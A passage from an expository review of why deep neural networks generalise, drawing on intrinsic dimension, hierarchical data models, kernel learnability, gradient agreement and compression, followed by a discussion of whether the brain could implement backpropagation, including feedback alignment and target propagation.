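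Pope and colleagues then trained classifiers to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds. The classifiers needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy when the pictures had a higher intrinsic dimension. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, without changing the intrinsic dimension, made little difference. Datasets of real photographs with a higher intrinsic dimension also mostly needed more examples, but there were exceptions, and Pope and colleagues concluded that other properties of the data matter too.

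Low dimension alone can't explain why learning is possible. Even in 26 dimensions, dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10²⁶ cells, while ImageNet has only 1.28 million training images. A smooth target function would need fewer examples, but Cagnetta and colleagues argue that it would have to be unrealistically smooth. They also point out that kernel methods, which use a fixed measure of similarity, already benefit from both low dimension and smoothness. These properties therefore don't explain why deep networks do better than kernel methods on many datasets.

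### Locality and translation symmetry

Nearby pixels often belong to the same edge or object, and an ear is still an ear wherever it appears in the picture. A convolutional layer builds in both facts by sliding one small filter over the whole image, using the same weights at every position. A fully connected layer needs 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, weights to turn a 32 × 32 grid of numbers into another of the same size, while a 3 × 3 filter needs only nine.

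A learner can need far less data when the right answer is a sum of contributions from small patches of an image. With 3 × 3 patches, it has to cover 10⁹ cells in a nine-dimensional space, instead of 10¹⁰²⁴ cells in the space of whole images. Cagnetta and colleagues report that the amount of data convolutional networks need for such tasks depends on the size of the patch, even in lazy training. But a sum over patches can't express a relation between distant parts of an image, such as whether its left and right halves match.

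Wilson argues that encouraging such regularities is better than imposing them. In work Wilson describes, networks with a soft preference for rotation symmetry did as well on molecules as networks with the symmetry built in. When the symmetry was only approximate, the networks with the soft preference did much better.

Transformers can learn translation symmetry from data without having it built in. After training, a vision transformer can respond more consistently to shifted images than a convolutional network does. This is possible because convolutional networks are not perfectly symmetric in practice. When they reduce an image's resolution, a small shift can change which details survive. Wilson suggests that transformers find symmetries because a symmetry lets a network describe the data more briefly, but this has not been established.

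However, learning a regularity takes data. Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, with a large vision transformer. GoogLeNet did better on CIFAR-10, and the transformer did better on the much larger ImageNet. A weighted combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, performed well on both.

### Hierarchical composition

A face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these consists of edges. Many researchers think deep networks work well because their successive layers can combine simple parts like these into larger ones. Cagnetta and colleagues made this idea precise with an artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model.

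The model starts with a class label and replaces it with a short string of high-level symbols. It then replaces each of those with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for *L* levels. Each symbol has *m* possible replacements, which are synonyms of each other, and no string can come from two different symbols. The learner is given only the final string and the label. In the original model the rules are random, but a small case with chosen rules is easier to follow:

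- Class 1 becomes AB or AC.
- Class 2 becomes BA or CB.
- A becomes xy or zx.
- B becomes yy or xz.
- C becomes zz or yx.

Class 1 might become AB and then xyxz. There are 16 possible strings, eight in each class. A learner could memorise all 16, but it could also discover the hidden symbols by counting how often each pair of letters occurs with each class. These are the frequencies for the last two letters:

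| Last two letters | Hidden symbol | Share of strings in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| xy or zx | A | 0% |
| yy or xz | B | 50% |
| zz or yx | C | 100% |

Synonyms have the same frequencies because they come from the same hidden symbol. Once the learner has grouped the pairs, it can replace each pair with one symbol, which halves the length of the string. It then has only four combinations of hidden symbols left to learn.

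Counting works only if the training set is large enough. Suppose there are *n* classes and *v* symbols at each level. For a given class and position, the true frequencies of the different strings vary by a relative amount of about √(*mv*/*m*^*L*), and this variation is the signal. With *P* training examples, each string occurs with each class about *P*/(*nmv*) times, so chance changes its frequency by a relative amount of about √(*nmv*/*P*). The signal matches the noise when

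*P* = *n* × *m*^*L*

Suppose there are eight classes, eight symbols, eight synonyms and three levels, and each symbol becomes a pair. The strings then have eight letters, and about 17 million are possible, but the formula gives only 4,096 examples. A fourth level raises the number of possible strings to about 3 × 10¹⁴ and the number of examples to 32,768.

In experiments, deep convolutional networks needed about as many examples as the formula predicts. At the same training-set size, their inner layers stopped responding to swaps between synonyms. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. Deep networks also failed under lazy training, so depth helps only if the network learns features.

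Cagnetta and colleagues also removed the correlations between the low-level strings and the class while keeping the hierarchy. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The hierarchy is therefore useful only if the low-level strings provide some information about the class.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn such tasks from roughly *m*^*L* examples when it has the same branching structure as the data and its layers are trained one at a time. The proof leaves open whether shallow networks must fail and whether the usual method of training all the layers together always succeeds.

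Applying the model to real images requires guessing its parameters. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of about 1,000 to 30,000 training examples. Modern networks need a comparable number, but the range is wide and nobody has measured the number of synonyms in real images.

### Measuring the match between data and learner

Kernel regression, which describes infinitely wide networks in lazy training, makes it possible to measure how well a learner's inductive bias suits a task.

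Any target function can be written as a sum of standard patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, which is large if the pattern gives similar values to inputs that are similar according to the kernel. Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, gives an approximate formula for how well kernel regression recovers a pattern with eigenvalue λ, on a scale from 0 to 1:

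learnability = λ / (λ + *C*)

The number *C* falls as the training set grows, and the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to the number of training examples. For a problem with only four possible inputs and eigenvalues of 9, 3, 1/3 and 1/9, this gives:

| Training examples | λ = 9 | λ = 3 | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
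| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With two examples, the learner recovers most of a target that follows the first pattern but little of a target that follows the last. Changing the kernel can improve recovery of some patterns only by worsening recovery of others, because the total across patterns is fixed. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for kernels. The learner generalises well only if most of the target lies along patterns with large eigenvalues.

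Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) make a related argument in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*. They use the Jacobian, a table of how each output on each training example changes with each weight. In typical networks, a few directions in this table are strong and the rest are weak. Gradient descent quickly fits the part of the labels that lies along the strong directions, and this part generalises. Fitting the rest takes longer and leads to overfitting. In their experiments, most of the true labels lay along the strong directions, while label noise fell along the weak ones.

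They also proved an error bound for networks with one hidden layer. Its first term is 2√*q*, where *q* is the share of the labels' squared size that lies along the weak directions. If *q* is 1%, this term alone is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees high accuracy only when the labels lie almost entirely along the strong directions. Unlike most kernel results, the theory also applies when training starts from an already trained network, whose strong directions may already suit the task.

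### Agreement between gradients

In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) argue that networks generalise because similar examples produce similar gradients, and so similar changes to the weights. When gradient descent averages these, the changes that similar examples share add up, while changes that help only one example are diluted.

Their illustration, which resembles the earlier example of benign overfitting, uses a linear model with four training examples, one shared feature and a private feature for each example. After adjusting for signs, each example's gradient has size 1 for both its own private weight and the shared weight. The average gradient still has size 1 for the shared weight but only ¼ for each private weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast and ends at 0.8, while the private weights end at 0.2. The shared weight lets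 the model predict new examples correctly, whereas without the shared feature the model can only memorise the training set.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure agreement by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients, then multiplying by the number of examples. The result is roughly how many examples each example helps, including itself. It is 2.5 with the shared feature (4 × 1.25/2) and 1 without it (4 × 0.25/1).

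They measured this on 50,000 ImageNet images while training ResNet-50, a standard deep convolutional network. The figure peaked at about 40 with real images and usually stayed below 5 with images of random pixels. The exception was AlexNet, an older network, whose figure reached 40 even on random pixels. But in its first layer the figure for random pixels was close to 1, so averaging over the whole network had hidden the difference between real and random images.

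Experiments that change the training method are stronger evidence. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced half the ImageNet images with noise. With ordinary SGD, the network memorised everything, and its training accuracy was 77 percentage points higher than its test accuracy. They then used the median of three batch gradients instead of the average, which removes changes that only a few examples support. The network learned the real images but not the noise, and the gap fell to 26 points. On MNIST with partly random labels, limiting the most extreme gradients in each batch also made wrong labels much harder to memorise.

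This helps explain why networks learn real labels differently from random ones, but not why the gradients of real examples agree, which depends on both the architecture and the data. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe their own theorem as extremely loose. In earlier work discussed in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), they called the connection between gradient agreement and generalisation "complicated".

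### The argument from low complexity

Goldblum and colleagues make a more general proposal, that real data and neural networks both favour short descriptions. They measure description length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Nearly all possible datasets are almost incompressible. For example, at most about one bit string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

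Unlike random labels, real labels can be compressed with the help of a trained network. Uncompressed, the CIFAR-10 training labels take up 166,000 bits, the same as random ones. If a network gave every correct label a probability of 0.9, someone who had the images and the network would need only about 7,600 bits to recover the labels. If the network itself were compressed to 80,000 bits, the total would be about 88,000, little more than half the original size. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large reductions of this kind on several image datasets and on most of the tabular datasets they tried.

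One test of whether the networks' bias is general used data about subjects such as airline delays, arranged as if each column were a pixel. Small convolutional networks predicted the labels well, although neighbouring columns had no special relation. Even untrained language models were more likely to produce repetitive strings of bits than irregular ones, which agrees with the results for random networks in the previous section.

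One objection is that this restates the puzzle. If networks generalise because the world produces data that match their bias towards a certain kind of simplicity, we still need to know why the world produces such data. The earlier criticism by Sterkenburg and colleagues, that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about the problem, applies here too. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that any hypothesis that is simple in one language is complex in another.

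The objection is partly right. Using a network to compress labels shows that the network fits them with a short description, which is close to what we wanted to explain. But the experiments with airline delays and untrained networks could have contradicted the claim of a shared bias, so the claim is testable.

More seriously, low complexity is not enough to make a task learnable. A very short program can decide whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, but Cagnetta and colleagues note that gradient-based methods can't learn to do this efficiently. The task is a special case of the hierarchy without correlations, on which their deep networks failed. A useful theory therefore has to identify which kinds of simplicity a network can learn, and from how much data.

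### Predicting learning curves from the data

Two recent studies measure the structure of real datasets and use it to predict how quickly error falls as the training set grows.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, treat images as if they came from a bell-shaped distribution that varies much more in some directions than in others. The patterns the kernel learns are then approximately polynomials. A polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions it uses, times a factor that depends on the kernel and the degree.

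Suppose this factor is 1 and the data has variances of 0.2 and 0.01 along two directions. The eigenvalue is 0.2 for a linear dependence on the first direction, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a quadratic dependence on it, and 0.01 for a linear dependence on the second. The kernel therefore learns the quadratic dependence on the first direction before the linear dependence on the second.

Karkada and colleagues used these eigenvalues, and an estimate of how much of the target lies along each polynomial, to predict test error accurately on sets of photographs including ImageNet. Networks that learned features also learned the polynomials in the predicted order. Unusually for a theory, the approximation was worse on simpler data, namely MNIST and tables, which are less like a bell-shaped distribution.

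A language model learns its own features, so a fixed kernel is a poor model of it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from two measurements of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−β). The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer. The uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks roughly as *n*^(−γ), where *n* is now the length of the context.

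The argument again compares signal with noise:

1. In a training text of *P* tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about *P*^(−1/2).
2. A real correlation stands out only if *n*^(−β) is larger than this, so the model can use context up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2β)).
3. Putting this distance into *n*^(−γ) gives the loss that more data could still remove, which is proportional to *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

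For TinyStories, a collection of short generated stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. With ten times as much text, the model should be able to use about 3.7 times as much context, and the removable loss should fall by about 35%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so the same increase in text should reduce the removable loss by about 28%. Both predictions agreed well with the loss curves of transformers trained from scratch, although neither was adjusted to fit those curves.

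The prediction depends partly on neural networks, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. But they got consistent values from several types of model, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. They also assume that a network quickly learns to use whatever context the data make available. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods not to do this, so the architecture still matters. Their tests covered contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current language models can use more than 100,000.

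### Distribution shift and shortcuts

All these results concern new examples from the same source as the training data. When the source changes (distribution shift), the structure the network relied on may no longer be there.

The model with four examples gives the shared feature a weight of 0.8 because that feature predicted every training label. If the feature points to the opposite answer in data from a new source, the output becomes −0.8 and every prediction is wrong, even though the model made no mistakes on data from its original source.

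A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer only in data from the training source. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass and no photograph of a camel does, a network can separate the two by detecting green. The gradients from all the cow photographs would push the network towards this rule, which is also local, low-dimensional and easy to describe. The same properties that help a network generalise within one source would therefore make it likely to learn this shortcut. Pope and colleagues cite earlier findings that image networks rely heavily on texture, which is also low-dimensional.

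Even careful attempts to recreate a dataset can slightly change the distribution it is drawn from. Goldblum and colleagues discuss work by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but the ranking of the best networks stayed almost the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop probably came from small distribution shifts rather than overfitting to the old test sets.

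Neural networks also learn shortcuts in tasks with exact rules. Goldblum and colleagues cite evidence that transformers do this on some simple step-by-step problems and then generalise poorly. They attribute this to the limited computation a transformer performs on each input, which prevents it from running many short programs that would always give the right answer.

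## Why backpropagation is thought not to describe the brain

The explanations of generalisation so far assume that the learner can obtain a gradient. A computer gets one by backpropagation, but neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s that a brain could not do the same. Some of their objections are about wiring: real neurons seem to lack connections or signals that the algorithm requires. Others are about the task, such as learning from labelled examples, and would apply even if a brain could compute perfect gradients.

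### Weight transport

As in the two-weight chain, a hidden neuron's error depends on the strengths of the connections that lead out of it. Suppose a hidden neuron feeds two output neurons through connections of strength 2 and 0.5. The first output should be higher by 1 and the second lower by 1. The hidden neuron's error is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so it should become more active. If the feedback connections had these two strengths swapped, the result would be −1.5, and learning would make the neuron less active instead.

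Synapses generally carry signals one way, so a brain using backpropagation would need a second set of connections, with matching strengths, to send errors back. The weight transport problem is how to get the strengths from one set to the other. Whittington and Bogacz report in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* that two-way connections between cortical neurons are much more common than chance would predict, but are not always present. Even where they exist, something would have to keep their strengths matched.

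This objection is weaker than it used to be. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network can learn with fixed, random feedback weights, because the forward weights gradually come to agree with them. In the slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton argues that if a return connection is missing, connections from other neurons with similar responses could learn to take its place. Exact copies of the forward weights therefore seem unnecessary, though some agreement between forward and feedback weights still has to develop. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*, random feedback needs much more data than backpropagation on large problems and in deeper networks.

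### Local and signed errors

Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the receiving neuron's error. The sender's activity is available at the synapse, but the receiver's error depends on all the neurons between it and the output. In an ordinary artificial network, a separate program calculates these errors. Rumelhart and colleagues thought that parallel hardware could easily update the weights by local computations, and an engineer can build a channel for errors into a chip. A biological synapse, however, has to rely on signals already nearby, such as the activity of the two neurons it connects.

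Some brain signals reach many synapses at once. Some neuroscientists have proposed that dopamine release, for example, shows whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. But every neuron receives the same signal, so it does not identify which synapses caused an error. When a child misnames a letter, the faulty synapses may be in visual areas, speech areas or somewhere in between. Whittington and Bogacz report that models using only a global signal learn slowly and scale badly to larger networks. *The brain as a blueprint* also considers dopamine unlikely to be the main means of credit assignment, though it could work with more specific feedback.

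Historically, a major criticism was that neurons lack local error signals, but this now has a partial answer. Cortex has many feedback connections, and several models, including predictive coding and O'Reilly's theory, use them to give each neuron information about its own error. These models show that networks with local learning rules can approximate backpropagation, but not that cortex does so.

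The backward signal can also be negative, unlike a firing rate. It must leave the forward activity unchanged, whereas feedback in the brain changes activity. For example, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues found in the 1990s that when a monkey fixes its gaze on an object, the neurons that represent the object become more active.

Hinton proposes that the rate at which a neuron's activity changes carries the error. Suppose an output neuron has an activity of 0.6, and feedback gradually moves it towards a target of 0.9. Its activity rises at a rate proportional to 0.3. If the target were 0.2, its activity would fall at a rate proportional to 0.4. The neuron can therefore signal an error of either sign for a limited time, even though its firing rate is always positive.

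The synapse would then have to respond to changes in activity, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a known way it might do so. Under this rule, a synapse typically grows stronger if the receiving neuron fires just after the sending one, and weaker if it fires just before. When the receiver's firing is speeding up, more of its spikes come after a given input than before it, so the synapse strengthens on balance. This makes the proposal more plausible, but the timing rule would be the same even if changes in firing had nothing to do with errors.

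The objection that backpropagation needs exact gradients is less serious. SGD works with gradients that are only right on average, and Hinton argues that SGD would also tolerate noisy error signals for the same reason. Systematically wrong signals would be a bigger problem.

### Separate phases and stored activity

A computer can easily alternate between forward and backward passes and keep the forward activities fixed in memory during the backward pass, but real neurons receive feedforward and feedback signals all the time.

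Many of the biological alternatives have phases too. One family of models uses the fact that the weight change for an output neuron, (target − prediction) × input, is the difference between target × input and prediction × input. The network can therefore strengthen connections between neurons that are active together while the output neurons are at their target values, and weaken such connections while it is only predicting. The only non-local information required is which phase the network is in.

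Whittington and Bogacz say it is unclear whether the brain has a signal that could trigger the switch between phases across the whole network. One candidate is a brain rhythm such as the theta rhythm of the hippocampus, which has roughly eight cycles a second. Neurons could make predictions in one part of each cycle and receive targets in another. A newer model moves the outputs gradually towards the target and needs only one learning rule, but the objection about phases is still open because the model needs a signal that a target is present. Without that signal, its synapses would also change during ordinary prediction.

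Learning sequences is even harder. Rumelhart and colleagues treated each time step of a network with internal loops as a separate layer, with the same weights in every layer. The backward pass runs from the last time step to the first and uses the output of every unit at every step, so the network has to store all those outputs. It also has to average the gradients for each weight over all the steps. For a three-second spoken sentence divided into 10-millisecond steps, each neuron needs 300 stored values, in the right order.

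It is hard to see where a neuron would store such a record or how it would read it backwards. Random feedback weights don't solve this problem, because they only help carry errors between layers. For speech and movement, this seems to be one of the strongest remaining objections to standard backpropagation.

### Spikes and Dale's principle

Artificial units usually send a continuously varying number, whereas most cortical neurons communicate by spikes, which either occur or do not. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1, and its input is now 0.8. Raising a weight so that the input becomes 0.81 doesn't change the output, so the slope of the output with respect to the input is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so it can't send a useful error through such a neuron.

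Engineers avoid this problem with surrogate gradients. The network uses real spikes in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats the jump as a smooth curve. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) reports that the spiking networks that scale best depend on this method. Spikes therefore don't prevent gradient-based learning, but the method still uses backpropagation, so the other objections apply to it.

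Hinton suggests treating spikes as random samples of an underlying firing rate. The spikes then give the right gradient on average, plus noise that might improve generalisation. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for about 10⁹ seconds, which is 100,000 synapses per second of life. The brain, like many artificial networks, may therefore have far more adjustable connections than examples. Hinton argues that noisy activity reduces overfitting much as averaging the predictions of many networks does. This is an argument for why spikes could be useful, but it is not evidence that they evolved for this purpose.

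A biological neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, a regularity known as Dale's principle. An artificial unit can excite one neighbour and inhibit another, and training can change the sign of any of its weights. This difference now looks like a weak objection to backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* cites work in which networks that obeyed Dale's principle trained as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that inhibition kept the excitatory signals centred and on a standard scale. Later work extended the idea to networks with internal loops.

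### Objections to the task

The objections about weight transport and local errors would not apply to a network that measured its gradients by nudging each weight. But the network would still need a target and a loss, and would still learn by making many small changes.

Grossberg (2020) objects in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* that classical backpropagation requires a teacher to supply the right output on every trial. A parent can tell a child the name of a letter, but no one can tell the child which motor cortex neurons should fire to say it. Strictly, backpropagation needs targets only for the output neurons and calculates the errors of the others, but if the outputs are muscle commands, even those targets are usually missing.

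Self-supervised training weakens the objection about labels because the data supply the targets, such as the next token for a language model. An animal could also predict what it is about to see or hear and compare the prediction with what happens. Hinton's slides describe an earlier version of this idea, in which each layer first learns to reconstruct its input without labels, and labels are used only at the end to adjust the learned features. Self-supervision doesn't solve the problem for movement, where an animal can observe the result of its action but not which action would have been better.

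Grossberg also objects that backpropagation learns slowly, through small weight changes over many passes, and that learning something new can destroy old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A linear model with two weights shows this forgetting. Suppose the model has learned weights of (1, 1), which give an output of 2 for the input (1, 1). It then trains only on the input (1, 0) with target 3. Gradient descent raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, so the output for the old input becomes 4. The weights (3, −1) would fit both examples, but the current loss doesn't include the old one.

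Engineers usually avoid forgetting by mixing old and new examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) instead slow changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Grossberg compares such additions to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system, and argues that Kirkpatrick's method depends on off-line calculations that use information a synapse would not have. The criticism identifies a real difference between people and standard networks. But forgetting results from following the gradient of the current examples alone, so a biologically plausible rule that followed the same gradient would forget too. The need for many passes over the data is less fundamental, since language models can learn from text they mostly see only once.

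Standard training reduces a single loss, one number for the whole network. An animal has no obvious equivalent, since survival is too distant and too rare an outcome to guide each synapse. This is a good objection to treating the brain as one network with one loss, but a much weaker objection to the idea that a particular part of the brain reduces its own loss, such as the error in predicting what the animal will see next.

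### The debate from 1987 to 2020

Much of this list is almost as old as the popular form of backpropagation. *Competitive Learning* (Grossberg, 1987) appeared the year after Rumelhart and colleagues' paper and compared backpropagation with several other models of cognition, including adaptive resonance theory, which Grossberg had introduced in 1976. Weight transport was among the problems critics raised in these years. In 1988 Grossberg listed 17 differences between backpropagation and adaptive resonance, including that backpropagation learns off-line and adaptive resonance learns in real time.

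Crick (1989) brought the criticism to a wider audience in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, calling most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". He thought it "unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", and this was the usual view among neuroscientists for about thirty years.

Some researchers always disagreed. O'Reilly showed in the 1990s that two-way connections could let a network approximate backpropagation. In 1997 Mu-ming Poo's team published experiments in *Nature*, and Newswise (1997) quotes Poo as saying that at least part of backpropagation was biologically plausible. In 2007, after the organisers of a major AI conference had refused to include a workshop, Hinton presented a theory of how the brain might do backpropagation at an unofficial one.

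Interest revived after about 2014, when the success of deep networks made the question seem worth reopening. Lillicrap's work on random feedback weights appeared in 2016, and in 2017 Yoshua Bengio's group published equilibrium propagation, which compares a network's activity before and after a small push towards the target. But in a 2017 interview Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, doubted that the brain works that way, and suggested that researchers "throw it all away and start over". One of his reasons was that people clearly don't need so much labelled data. That objection applies to learning from labelled examples rather than to the connections backpropagation would need in the brain.

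In 2019 Whittington and Bogacz described several models with local learning rules that performed about as well as ordinary networks on standard tests such as recognising handwritten digits. They concluded that the old dogma that backpropagation is too complicated for a brain was wrong. Those tests are easy by current standards, so this conclusion is better supported for small networks than for large ones.

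In 2020 Lillicrap and colleagues, including Hinton, accepted much of the original criticism, agreeing that it is difficult to see how cortical feedback could deliver the error signals that strict backpropagation requires. They proposed instead that feedback changes neurons' activity, and that synapses use the resulting differences to approximate the error signals locally. If a neuron's activity rises from 5 to 7 when feedback arrives, the difference of 2 is the local signal that the neuron should have been more active. On this view, the brain could follow an approximate gradient without running strict backpropagation.

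### Does the brain approximate gradients?

Some researchers think the brain does use backpropagation. Konrad Kording, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that brains could do backpropagation in many ways, and that evolution presumably found one because it is so useful. Some indirect support comes from networks trained by backpropagation, which develop responses similar to those in parts of the brain, although the similarity could also come from the task or the architecture. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest successful networks of every kind still rely on backpropagation or its close relatives. This suggests that hard problems require something like a gradient, but today's chips also suit backpropagation better than local learning rules, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

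The claim that the brain approximates gradients means little without a measure of how closely it does so. Any sufficiently small change to the weights that lowers the loss points at least partly downhill, so every rule that steadily improves performance by small steps follows the gradient to some extent. In a network with a million weights, a step in a random direction typically changes the loss only about a thousandth as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. A rule that tries random steps and keeps the helpful ones therefore improves extremely slowly. The claim is interesting only if the brain's changes are much better aligned with the gradient than such random steps are.

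Others think that the brain learns by a different principle. In adaptive resonance theory, a network compares each input with its stored pattern for a category. If they match closely enough, the network refines that category, and otherwise it tries another or creates a new one. An unfamiliar input therefore leaves most old memories unchanged, which helps the network avoid catastrophic forgetting. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025), the input and the desired output push a network with internal loops into a stable state, and a local rule then makes that state more stable. The method learned a harder version of the MNIST digits without calculating or explicitly approximating a gradient. These examples show that useful learning doesn't have to start from a gradient, but neither approach has matched backpropagation on the large problems where credit assignment is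 hardest.

Another view is that the question is badly posed, because the brain contains many learning systems. The hippocampus can store an event quickly, while the neocortex appears to build up knowledge more slowly, and dopamine is important for learning from rewards. Even a single neuron may use several learning rules. Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, describe experiments on mice in which synapses on different branches of the same neuron followed different rules, only some of which depended on the neuron's own firing.

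This seems right as a warning against a single answer for the whole brain, but the question still makes sense for particular regions. One can ask whether synapses in the visual cortex change in roughly the direction that would improve recognition, and whether the hippocampus does something else. Different rules on different branches could also combine into a change that follows the gradient closely, so finding several rules does not by itself exclude gradient-like learning.

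## Learning rules designed to work in a brain

Most proposals for how the brain assigns credit change each synapse by some version of the same formula:

weight change = step size × sender's activity × teaching signal at the receiver

A positive teaching signal means the receiving neuron should be more active. Backpropagation also uses a teaching signal, which is the receiving neuron's error with the sign reversed. The proposed learning rules differ mainly in how a useful teaching signal reaches the receiving neuron.

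Learning without a teaching signal is possible but limited. Hebbian learning, the oldest such method, strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, trained the hidden layers of a network on handwritten digits with a Hebbian rule and used errors only at the output. The hidden neurons became highly selective, but many responded to the average image of a digit and some to several digits, so the network classified poorly.

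### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, so the feedback connections don't have to match the strengths of the forward ones. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can work nearly as well as using the forward weights to send errors back, as backpropagation does.

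In the two-weight chain from the first section, the input is 1, *w*₁ is 0.5, *w*₂ is 2 and the target is 2. The output is 1, so its teaching signal is +1. Backpropagation multiplies this signal by *w*₂ to get the hidden unit's signal, while feedback alignment multiplies it by a fixed number. The update for *w*₂ is the same in both cases. With a step size of 0.1, one step changes the loss from 0.5 to the following values:

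| Feedback weight | Signal at the hidden unit | New *w*₁ | New *w*₂ | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (backpropagation) | +2 | 0.7 | 2.05 | 0.16 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.6 | 2.05 | 0.30 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.05 | 0.70 |

Feedback of 1 has the right sign, so the chain learns, but more slowly. With feedback of −1, the loss rises at first, peaking at about 7.6 after eight steps, when *w*₁ has fallen to about −1.1. The hidden value is then negative while the output is still too low, so the update for *w*₂, which is always correct, lowers *w*₂. At the twelfth step *w*₂ becomes negative, so the feedback, which has stayed fixed at −1, now has the right sign and is useful. Two steps later *w*₁ is −2.57, *w*₂ is −0.74 and the loss is below 0.01.

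The same thing happens in larger networks, though the effect is usually weaker. The random feedback determines how the early weights change, so those weights come to carry information about it. This affects the hidden activity, and therefore how the later weights change, so that they gradually come to resemble the feedback weights. Lillicrap and colleagues showed this by training in stages. They changed only the early weights, then only the later ones, then the early ones again. In the last stage, the random feedback trained the early weights effectively.

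The teaching signals for a layer only need to point within 90 degrees of the ones that backpropagation would send. Suppose two hidden neurons feed one output through weights of 2 and 0.5, and their feedback weights are 1 and −1. The second neuron gets a signal with the wrong sign, but the angle between (2, 0.5) and (1, −1) is only 59 degrees, so a small step still improves the output. In a simulated linear network, the angle started near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though it never reached zero. The network learned as fast as it did with backpropagation, while a rule that sent every neuron the same reward signal was slow.

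On MNIST, feedback alignment had a test error of 2.1% and backpropagation 2.4%. This shows that exact copies of the forward weights are unnecessary for an easy task, though the gap is too small to show that random feedback generalises better. Feedback alignment still had an error of only 2.4% with half of the forward and half of the feedback connections removed at random.

Feedback alignment therefore removes the weight transport objection, at least for small networks. The simplest version still needs an error signal that can be negative and that changes a neuron's synapses without changing its activity. Lillicrap and colleagues built a network of randomly spiking neurons in which the forward and backward signals ran at the same time. Its feedback neurons fired at a baseline rate and signalled negative errors by firing less. The network had an error rate of 1.8% on MNIST.

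*Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that normalising each layer's output makes random feedback work better in deeper networks. But the error then also has to pass through the normalisation, which is a complicated calculation for a neuron.

Another solution is to let the feedback weights learn. If a forward weight and its feedback weight receive the same change at every step, and both also decay slightly, their initial difference fades. For example, a forward weight of 2 and a feedback weight of −1 start 3 apart. With a decay of 1% per step, they differ by about 0.15 after 300 steps. But the two synapses are on different neurons, so this still requires a mechanism that gives both the same change.

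### Target propagation and dendrites

Target propagation gives each hidden neuron a target activity instead of an error. Ideally, the feedback connections compute the inverse of the forward ones, which gives the hidden activity that would have produced the desired output.

Target propagation can differ considerably from backpropagation. Suppose hidden neuron A feeds output A through a weight of 2, hidden neuron B feeds output B through a weight of 0.5, and both outputs should rise by 1. Backpropagation sends a signal of 2 to neuron A and 0.5 to neuron B, because neuron A has more effect on the loss. Target propagation sets targets 0.5 higher for neuron A and 2 higher for neuron B, because these changes would produce exactly the right outputs. Both methods move the neurons in a direction that reduces the loss, but only backpropagation gives the gradient.

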